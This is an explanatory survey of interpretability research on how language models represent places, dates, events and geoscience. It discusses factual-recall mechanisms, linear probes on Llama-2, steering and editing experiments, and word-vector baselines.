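# How language models encode places, dates, events and earth science, and what has been shown about it

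## How a model's knowledge is studied, and why places, dates and events are harder

Developers build a large language model by training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. No one enters facts by hand, but the trained model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", can usually give Dublin's rough latitude, and will normally put the Easter Rising before the Irish Civil War. This knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It shows up in the activations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer as it processes a prompt. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information the activations carry and how the model uses it.

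Most research on what language models know has used facts with a subject, a relation and a one-word answer. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, makes that form part of its definition of knowledge. Under this definition, a model has mastered a fact if it can complete a statement of the fact, with the key word deleted, using any of a set of correct answers. For "The president of the United States in 2024 is", the set contains "Biden", "Joe Biden" and other ways of writing the name. This definition suits capitals and presidents much better than latitudes, dates, sequences of events and the ages of rocks, which the survey left out.

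### Inside a transformer

Almost every model in this research is a transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. It turns each token into a vector, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

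leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors of all the tokens after layer $\ell$. Written out in full, it is just the starting vectors plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its additive form makes experiments practical, because one can delete a single contribution, or swap in another, and let the rest of the model run.

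Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one token to another. Each attention block contains several heads. A head computes a query vector $q$ for the current token, and a key $k$ and a value $v$ for that token and each one before it. It scores the query against each key by $q \cdot k / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each vector, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the current token's residual stream.

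The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a much larger set of neurons, the function $\sigma$ (in the original transformer) sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original size. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account of how an MLP could store a fact. At the token "Jordan", some weights in $W_1$ respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, $\sigma$ suppresses accidental matches, and weights in $W_2$ add what training has associated with that person. Real neurons are seldom this selective, and many respond to several unrelated things.

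### How the model gets to "Dublin"

The best-known account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters and are small and old by present standards. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly. In their account of the Irish example, the early MLP layers add many associations with the country, including Dublin, at the token "Ireland". Information about the relation, "the capital of", reaches the last token of the prompt, "is". At that last token, attention heads in the upper layers then extract "Dublin" from the information accumulated at "Ireland".

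Geva and colleagues measured the enrichment of the subject by using the model's own output layer to convert the activation at the subject's last token into scores over the vocabulary. They then calculated what share of the 50 top-scoring tokens occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the output of early MLPs, ten layers at a time, reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Meng and colleagues had located facts in mid-layer MLPs the year before, so this result shifted the emphasis to earlier layers.

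To trace how information reaches the last token, the researchers blocked that token's attention to other tokens over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, so the researchers concluded that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

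The evidence for extraction is the least complete. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2, the eventual answer was the top-scoring word in at least one attention update to the last token. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own activation, so the attention heads were selecting it. But for nearly a third of prompts, no attention layer visibly extracted the answer, and Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading activations as vocabulary scores is only approximate.

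### What later work disputes

The emphasis on early layers has held up fairly well. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) is about models that take images as well as text. Copying MLP activations into such a model from the language model it was built on restored factual answers best when the activations came from early layers.

The idea that a fact is stored in one place has less support. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers the subject's activation has to pass through before the model can answer. For example, they ran the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" while feeding some layers the activations from the matching prompt about Bill Gates. They then searched for a set of layers that still yields "German" when only those layers receive Merkel's activations, and from which no layer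 can be removed without losing that answer. They did this for 2,000 prompts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On average, the answer was ready after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, but it took several layers to produce, and a third of the sets in Llama and over three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer along the way. For roughly 80% of facts, a different, deeper set of layers could also produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model ever uses these alternative sets in an ordinary run.

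Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model do what. Wang and colleagues cite work by Lv and colleagues in which attention heads carry the subject to the last token and MLPs apply the relation. These roles differ from those in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Word order may also matter. Hochman and colleagues review earlier studies which found that when the relation follows the subject, as in "Ireland's capital is", recall can also happen at the relation and at the final token.

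Attempts to edit facts have most seriously challenged the idea that a model stores a fact at a particular site. If a fact is stored in a certain layer, changing that layer's weights should be the best way to change the fact. Peter Hase and three co-authors tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that editing a different layer is often more effective. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edit had to be made at that site, or even that the site was a good choice.

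This disagreement is partly about what "Where is the fact?" means. It can mean where an observer can read the fact, where intervening changes the model's answer, or which weights to edit to replace the fact. These may be different places, and almost no one has compared all three on the same facts in the same model.

### Probes, patches and dictionaries

Vocabulary scores are little use for reading a latitude out of an activation, since no single token means 53.35° north. For quantities, researchers usually train a linear probe. They put the activations for $n$ items, say the names of cities, into a matrix $A$ with one row of $d$ numbers per city, and the true latitudes and longitudes into a matrix $Y$. With both centred on zero, ridge regression picks the weights

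$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. It matters because $d$ often runs to several thousand, and with as many dimensions as cities an unpenalised probe can generally fit any values at all, true or random. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read latitude, longitude and dates from Llama-2. The usual score, on items that the probe did not see in training, is

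$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, guessing the mean every time gives 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean gets a negative number.

A high score can still mislead, because a probe can do well by memorising word identities, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they give each word a random label and train the probe to predict it. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its score on the real ones is little evidence that the model encodes the information being tested.

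Probing only reads. To find out whether an activation makes a difference, researchers interfere with it. Geva and colleagues' zeroing of MLPs is an example of ablation, which means switching a component off and seeing what the model stops doing. Activation patching copies something in instead, and takes three runs, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) sets out plainly. In the Irish case, a clean run on "The capital of Ireland is" records the activations. A corrupted run on "The capital of France is" gives "Paris". The patched run repeats the corrupted one but replaces a single activation with its counterpart from the clean run. Let $m$ be the model's score for "Dublin" minus its score for "Paris". Then

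$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

is near 1 if that one activation is enough to bring Dublin back, and near 0 if it has no effect. Ablation tests something else, namely whether the model can do without the component. A small effect there can deceive, because other components sometimes take over the work of the missing one.

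Both probing and patching require the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that encodes an activation $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then decodes $z$ back into an approximation $D(z)$ of the original. Its training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

so that accurate reconstruction trades off against using few entries. Each entry corresponds to a direction in activation space, which researchers call a feature and label by reading the passages that activate it most. Barez and colleagues list what goes wrong. In a poorly tuned autoencoder 10 to 50% of the features may hardly ever activate, several features may duplicate one concept, and a specific feature can absorb part of a more general one.

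### Decoded, used, explained

These methods support claims of very different strength, which are easy to confuse. A good probe score shows that someone with the activations and a fitted regression can recover the information, but the model itself may not use it. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether models use the information by deleting the direction a probe relies on from the activations and checking whether the model's performance suffered. They found that how well a probe could decode a property did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on it.

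Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in more detail. They applied an existing probe for true and false statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked those features by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False output is to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the figures were 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones, so the difference looks real but not very large. The experiment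 also covered only one model and one kind of answer.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tests separately whether a probe can decode a later event in a story and whether steering (deliberately shifting the activations) changes which events the model goes on to write. The second test is needed because information about a later event might be present only because it helps to predict the current word.

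Showing that a model uses some information doesn't explain how the model computed it. An explanation has to identify the parts involved, describe what each contributes and predict what happens when one of them changes. The account of "Dublin" is a claim of this kind, and it is still disputed after three years of work on one-word answers. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens is much harder to analyse.

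### What the 2024 survey left out

Wang and colleagues write that, because of "current research constraints", their survey does not go into space, time, event-based knowledge or geoscience. They cite one work each for space, time and geoscience and none for events.

Researchers have built specialised language models for fields including geoscience and ocean science, but Wang and colleagues think it is unclear whether such models can acquire complex scientific knowledge at all. They ask whether domain knowledge, such as mathematics, shares the mechanisms of textual knowledge or has "more intricate mechanisms of knowledge acquisition". They do not answer the question, and they note that few people have studied it.

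A language model learns about places, history and rocks from text, including sentences such as "Cork lies about 220 kilometres south-west of Dublin". It isn't given a map, so any map in its activations has to come from sentences like that one. The knowledge itself can fairly be called "beyond text" in form, because a position is a pair of numbers, a history is an ordering, and a rock sequence is a stack of layers with ages. Wang and colleagues use a similar phrase when they write that biomedicine needs "understanding that extends beyond natural language".

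### Why these kinds of knowledge are harder to study

One reason places and dates are harder to study is that the answer is a quantity and often takes more than one token. Dublin lies at about 53.35° north and 6.26° west, and a model has to write those numbers as several tokens. Much of the evidence on recall comes from studies that avoid this problem. Geva and colleagues counted the first token as the answer, even if it was only the "Wash" of "Washington", and Hochman and colleagues kept only facts with single-token answers.

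Quantities can also be nearly right. A test for exact matches marks a model wrong whether it puts Dublin 40 kilometres from its true position or in Lisbon, even though the first answer is much better. The test should instead measure the error in kilometres or years and judge its size by the subject. For example, a five-year error is much more serious in the date of a smartphone than in the date of a pharaoh.

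Group membership can pass for position, and this is probably the easiest trap to fall into. Suppose a probe has picked up only which country each city is in, and predicts the country's average latitude every time. Its score is then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance within countries}}{\text{total variance}} .$$

Suppose latitude has a standard deviation of 25° across all the cities and 3° within a typical country. A probe that has learned only the average latitude of each country would then have an $R^2$ of $1 - 9/625$, or about 0.986. It would look almost perfect but couldn't tell whether Cork is north or south of Dublin. One defence is a held-out group test, where researchers train the probe without any Irish cities and then test it on Irish cities. A probe that has learned only one value per country should do poorly on this test.

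The model need not use the same coordinates we do. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes. There is therefore no reason to expect one number in the list to be latitude. A map of Ireland turned by 30 degrees holds the same information, though its edges no longer line up with north. A linear probe can still read rotated coordinates, but curves are harder. Longitudes of 179° east and 179° west are next to each other on the ground but 358 apart as numbers, and months wrap around in the same way from December to January. When a probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a shape that the probe cannot read.

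Some answers depend on the date. Wang and colleagues' example includes the words "in 2024". Without them, the answer "Biden" was correct until 20 January 2025 and wrong after that. The training text of a recent model contains many sentences written before and after that date.

An event has many parts, and no single fill-in-the-blank sentence can test whether a model knows them all. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 was a shock followed by a tsunami and fires that burned for days, and it had causes, places, victims and a long political aftermath. A model could give the year correctly and still put the tsunami before the shock.

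Earth science adds another difficulty because much of its record is not in text. Geologists keep it in maps, microscope images of rock, and well logs, which are continuous measurements taken down a borehole. A model trained only on text might learn from a published article that there is porous sandstone at 2,000 metres, but it would not have the log behind the article, which shows how the rock changes every few centimetres.

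## Reading latitude, longitude and dates from Llama-2

Most research on how language models encode places and dates builds on an experiment in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only to predict text learns just a huge collection of correlations or a compact model of the world that the text describes. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a literal map inside language models, mainly Llama-2, a family that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

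### Six lists of names

The researchers compiled six datasets, three of places and three of dated items, with 186,669 entries in all. The world places are cities, lakes, buildings and other sites from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and each has an English Wikipedia article with at least 5,000 views over three years. The US list adds counties, colleges and zip codes. The New York list comes from the city's records and includes schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The dated items are historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

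With lists like these, if one building of a university is in the training data and another is in the test data, a probe can locate the second from what it learned about the first. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all the buildings of a New York complex, and all the works of one artist or author, on the same side of the train-test split. About a quarter of the world place names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote such names as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the token "Iowa" directly, though attention can still carry information about the state forward to "County".

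For each item, they ran the name through the model, usually with no other text, and saved the residual stream at the last token of the name. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token is the first with access to the whole name. They then trained a separate ridge probe for every layer. An activation has 4,096 entries in the 7B model and 8,192 in the 70B model. Each list has more names than that, so a probe can't fit arbitrary values exactly, but it can still memorise a good deal.

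These are the $R^2$ scores on test items for linear probes placed 60% of the way up each model:

| Dataset | Items | Quantity | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
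| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

### What the probes recovered

The world scores are high, but a score of 0.91 still means a typical error of $\sqrt{1 - 0.91} = 0.3$ standard deviations of the true values. If the longitudes in the list had a standard deviation of 70°, the probe would typically miss by 21°, or about 2,300 kilometres at the equator. That would usually put a city on the right continent, but often in the wrong country.

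Scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This fits the account by Geva and colleagues, in which early MLP layers add information associated with a subject at its last token. Bigger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than six models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open research family. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the amount of training text explains the gap, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

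Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the world test on many smaller models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and found some geographical information even in tiny ones. To check that large models weren't scoring well just because their activation vectors have more dimensions, they lengthened the vectors by repeating them, and the scores fell slightly. This check is weak because repeating a vector adds no information for a linear probe to use. They also found that errors shrank on every continent as models grew, but the gaps between continents did not close, and errors became more unequal across countries. In most of the Pythia models, errors were somewhat smaller for places in countries whose names occur often in the training text. A place's population made no difference.

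Spelling alone can account for part of the score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained probes only on counts of every run of two to four characters in each name. They reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 on the world places, 0.46 on the US places and 0.60 on the historical figures. The 70B probe still explains $(0.911 - 0.61)/(1 - 0.61)$, or 77%, of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained in the world data.

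The New York result does not hold up, because spelling alone scores 0.33, which beats the 7B and 13B probes and is about level with the 70B one. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the 70B model's lead on New York as a hint that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities, but Garg points out that a larger model might just make better use of the borough names and numbers in the text. The result for songs, films and books is the most secure of the six, since spelling scores only 0.16 and the 70B probe scores 0.885.

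Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 neurons. If the model stored latitude nonlinearly, this probe should have done much better than the linear one. Its R² was at most 0.02 higher on any dataset, and nearly 0.1 lower on headlines in the 7B model. They took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them.

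Gurnee and Tegmark also restricted the probes to the largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. With only a few components, the probes put places and dates in roughly the right order, but they needed many more to get the values right. They concluded that the ordering is prominent in the activations and that the probe needs its extra parameters mainly to convert the model's scale into degrees and years.

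Probes did about as well on a bare name as on the same name after a request for the information, such as "What is the latitude and longitude of", so the model seems to retrieve a place's location whether or not it is asked to. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them less. The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop to each headline and probing the full stop instead of the last word, possibly because the model stores a summary of a sentence at its full stop.

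### Adding up countries

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that their probes could succeed even if the model had no map. Suppose the model has a direction $u_c$ of length one for each country $c$, at right angles to all the others, and that the activation for any place in the country contains $u_c$. A probe with the weights

$$w = \sum_c \mathrm{lat}_c \, u_c$$

would then output $w \cdot u_c = \mathrm{lat}_c$, the country's average latitude, for every place in it. All the geography would come from the coordinates in the probe's training data.

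A held-out group test can catch this. The weights of a ridge probe are a combination of the activations in its training data. If the training data includes no Irish places, and the Irish direction is at right angles to every activation in it, then $w \cdot u_{\text{Ireland}} = 0$. The probe can then do no better than to place Ireland at the average position of the training places.

Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time from the world data. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries for the historical figures, decades for the songs, films and books, and years for the headlines. They scored these tests by proximity error, because an error of 500 kilometres is much more serious on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. For a place $i$ with true position $y_i$ and predicted position $\hat y_i$, among $n$ places, this is

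$$\mathrm{PE}_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, j : \lVert \hat y_j - y_i \rVert < \lVert \hat y_i - y_i \rVert \,\}.$$

Cork's score is the fraction of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Cork than Cork's own predicted position is. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random predictions average 0.5.

In the 70B model, the average error for world places was 0.071 when the probe's training data included other places in the same country, and 0.164 when it did not. The error also rose in the US data, from 0.121 to 0.188, and in the New York data, from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. A larger model helped very little with the world places, where the 7B model's errors were 0.071 and 0.170.

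Gurnee and Tegmark's plots show that the probe placed held-out countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance, so it predicted relative position better than absolute position. They call this weak evidence that the probe extracts something the model has learned and memorises only the conversion to human coordinates.

The result counts against the simplest alternative, in which the model represents each country with a direction unrelated to the others. As Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, it doesn't rule out features for broader groups of countries. If the model has features for "in Europe", "English-speaking" and "island", a probe trained on Britain, France and Iceland could place Ireland fairly well even if the model doesn't represent latitude on a scale. The test also provides little evidence about how the model represents the layout of places within a country. A probe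 that put every Irish town at the same point in the Irish Sea would have a very low proximity error, even though it wouldn't place Cork south of Dublin.

Holding out dates from the probe's training data barely raised its error. For historical figures, the 70B model's error rose from 0.115 to 0.119. But most held-out centuries have a neighbouring century on each side in the training data, so the probe can interpolate. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that no representation it tested, including static word vectors, generalises well when the gaps are larger, with whole continents or periods missing.

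A latitude probe might also be adding up separate directions for the latitude of cities and the latitude of lakes. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole types of item out of the probe's training data. The 70B model's error on world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, which suggests that the types largely share a representation. The error on songs, films and books rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still ordered the held-out works well, so the larger error seems to come from dating a whole type too early or too late.

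*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives more direct evidence for groups. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as latitude, while Modell's method searches for the functions of position that a linear probe can predict best. For 17,381 US places in Llama-2-7B, it found functions that were easier to predict than latitude or longitude. After a rotation that makes each function close to zero in most places, many of the functions picked out a single state. For release dates, the most predictable function was nearly the date itself, although decades could also be told apart.

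This suggests that the model stores at least some of its geography by recording which state a place belongs to. It also fits a conjecture by Gurnee and Tegmark that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a blend of the nearest ones. On that view, the map and the groups are compatible. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) uses patterns in which words occur together to explain why linear probes can decode place and time.

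### Neurons that track place and time

None of this shows that Llama-2 uses the information the probes extract. To find out, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons in the MLP layers whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. A neuron with such input weights reads from the residual stream much as the probe does, but its weights come only from training on next-token prediction. They found several neurons whose weights predict latitude, longitude or date fairly well on their own, and across different types of item.

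They intervened on one of them, L19.3610 (neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7B model), which has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that name a work and its creator and end with "was written in 19", so that the next token supplies the decade. They then fixed the neuron at a series of values on every token of the prompt and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. They repeated the intervention on nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

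The experiment shows a causal effect, but on only three works. The neuron was also fixed on every token, including "written in 19", so the experiment can't show whether the neuron carries the date of this particular song to the answer or pushes the model towards later decades whatever the prompt is about.

The ablations are harder to interpret. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the model on Wikipedia articles with one neuron at a time set to zero, and listed the ten contexts in which its loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct next token) rose most. For one space neuron, L20.7573, nearly all of these contexts concerned climate. The largest rise, 2.1, came just before the code for a tropical savanna climate, and in natural logarithms it means the correct token became about eight times less likely. For another, L20.7423, several of the contexts were sentences like the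 one that lists Etna among the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe".

Both neurons clearly matter for text about places. But predicting a climate code or the word "Europe" needs only a rough region, and a list of the ten worst cases doesn't show how much a neuron matters on average. The results for L19.3610 are odder still, because only two of its ten worst contexts involved a year. Most of the others were titles, often of albums or singles, and the largest rise was about 1.1. Gurnee and Tegmark nonetheless regard the existence of these neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. The interventions support a more modest claim, that certain neurons correlated with place or date also affect some of the tokens the model predicts.

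### Shifting the model's answer

Modell's steering experiment is a better test for dates. It uses a curve in the activation space of Llama-2-7B along which release years run in order. Modell took 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and asked the model for the year of each. During each run, Modell added a multiple of the curve's point for a target year only to the activation at the last token of the title, then measured the probability that the model gave a year within two years of the target.

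The steering worked to some extent for many target years, and the model kept answering with a year except when the target was in the 1950s. The effect was greatest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, dropped sharply after layer 15 of 32 and was gone by layer 20. This would be expected if attention copies the date from the title to the end of the prompt around the middle of the network, because changing the title after that would be too late to affect the answer. The intervention changed only the title, so this is fairly good evidence that the model uses date information there when it answers.

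It is less certain that the information is specifically a date. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, trained probes to predict the number that the model itself gives when asked, and found that two to six dimensions hold nearly all the information the probes can use. They then shifted activations by varying amounts along one dimension at a time. Llama-2-13B normally answers correctly that Karl Popper was born in 1902, but as the shift along one dimension increased, its answer moved from 1880 to 2012. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the stated birth year was 0.84. For longitude, the correlation was only 0.55.

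These shifts also changed answers to other questions. Moving along a birth-year direction changed the year of death with a correlation of 0.68, which is partly reasonable, since the two dates can't be much more than a lifetime apart. But properties with no such link were also affected. Averaged over all pairs of properties, the correlation for side effects was 0.58 in the 13B model, compared with 0.85 for the intended effect. In the 7B model, the averages were 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model may have a general scale from small to large, which it converts into years or metres depending on the question. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar mixing in two newer models, where latitude, area and population show unnatural correlations.

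A model that can state a number can't always reason with it. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) tested a model only on entities whose values it could give when asked directly. The model correctly answered about 75% of yes/no questions comparing two birth or death years, but only 56% of those comparing two latitudes, where guessing would get about half.

### Editing a city's coordinates

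Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, ran the most direct early test of whether models use location. They trained probes to read the coordinates of cities in 100 countries from two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. Because longitude wraps around, they also trained probes to minimise distance over the surface of the globe instead of squared error. Nonlinear probes did consistently better than linear ones, contrary to the result for Llama-2. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the studies used different models, prompts and ways of averaging over tokens.

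Chen and colleagues then edited activations in the middle layers, using the probe to find small changes that would bring its prediction closer to a city's true position. In the first experiment, a separate classifier predicted the city's country from the model's last layer. Its accuracy rose as the edits grew. Edits in the opposite direction lowered it, and random noise had no effect. When they edited Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change its top prediction.

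This shows that a change in encoded position carries through to the last layer, but not that the model itself uses position, because the researchers trained the classifier too. They also computed the edits from each city's true coordinates, so the edits contained information about the right answer.

In the second experiment, which did not use the classifier, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence saying that a city "is located in the country of", while the researchers edited the layer 12 activation at the last token of the city's name. Edits towards the true position raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while edits away from it lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues think the gain was tiny because the model was already close to its best.

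The large loss is weak evidence, because 80 steps in a direction chosen to make the probe as wrong as possible can push an activation well outside the range the model normally produces, which could ruin its answers whatever the direction encodes. The tiny gain was consistent over 100 repetitions, so position probably has some effect on the answer. The evidence would have been more convincing if changing Tokyo's activation so that the probe placed it in Buenos Aires had made GPT-Neo write "Argentina".

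### Newer models and a single country

In April 2026, Decoupes and Guille applied linear decoding to more recent models in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*. They tested 29 versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the 1,000 largest municipalities in France. They fitted ridge probes to the last layer for 100 of these towns and measured the error in kilometres for the other 900. Because every town is in France, the probe has to locate towns within the country rather than just identify the country. A town's region could still reveal much of its position, though, and Decoupes and Guille report no baseline for region or spelling.

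Among models with 16-bit parameters, the error tended to fall with size up to 32 billion parameters. The 70B and 72B models fit on the researchers' single graphics card only at 4 bits per parameter, which allows 16 possible values for each. In that form they did no better than 7B or 14B models at full precision, and sometimes worse. Further training to follow instructions made coordinates harder to decode from Llama models but had little effect on Qwen and most of the Mistral models. Decoupes and Guille note that the Llama models may have lost some geographic information, or may still have it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

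The prompt affected the results more than it had in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment. Probes did clearly better when the prompt asked where the town was than when it gave only the name, and usually did best when it asked for coordinates in French. The choice of layer could explain why prompts mattered more here. Gurnee and Tegmark took their main results from earlier layers, while this experiment probed the last one. The last layer prepares the next token, so a town's position may be prominent there only if the answer requires it.

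The researchers also asked the models to write out the coordinates. The best, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, had an average error of 87 kilometres. Several smaller Mistral and Llama models had trouble with negative longitudes. Brittany extends to nearly 5° west of Greenwich, and these models put its towns about as far to the east, so the westernmost towns had the largest errors. The models seem to have roughly the right number for each town and only leave out the minus sign when writing it.

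## The same test run on fixed word vectors

Researchers recovered rough maps from text with much simpler methods well before Llama-2. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) studied 50 of the largest cities in the United States. They took samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. They used latent semantic analysis to compress each word's counts into a list of 300 numbers, so that words from similar contexts had similar lists. They then compared the cities' lists pair by pair and used a program to arrange the cities on a plane, placing those with similar lists close together.

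The method used no coordinates, yet one axis of the arrangement correlated with longitude, at 0.29 to 0.61 depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude, at 0.32 to 0.44. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so the method might have picked up little more than shared state names. To check, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often the city names occur within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text, and got correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. A group of 28 students from the Memphis area did much better. They marked the same cities on an almost blank sheet, and the average of their marks correlated with the true longitudes and latitudes at 0.81 and 0.83.

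An arrangement built from similarities alone has no fixed orientation. If you flip it, neighbouring cities are still neighbours, so the method can't show which end is north. The method does work on fictional places. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), Louwerse and Nick Benesh found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

Later studies fixed the orientation by fitting a regression to known positions, as a probe does. Most used static word vectors. A static vector is a list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that occur near it, and it stays the same wherever the word appears. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015) used such vectors to predict facts about countries and cities, with errors 30% below a baseline. In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (2017), Konkol, Brychcín and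 colleagues looked for the linear transformation that best fits word vectors to the real positions of cities.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared static vectors with early transformers on 3,527 cities. They measured how far each probe's error fell below that of a control probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the reduction was 56% for the larger version of BERT, 50% for Word2Vec (a static method from 2013) and 36% for GPT-2. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, 67%. Average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. They concluded that the transformers were not significantly better than Word2Vec overall.

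Language models became more accurate than fixed word vectors as they grew. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) lists mean errors of 2,612 kilometres for Word2Vec and 4,498 for GPT-2. LLaMA-13B, from the generation before Llama-2, wrote out coordinates for 89% of the cities, with a mean error of 864 kilometres.

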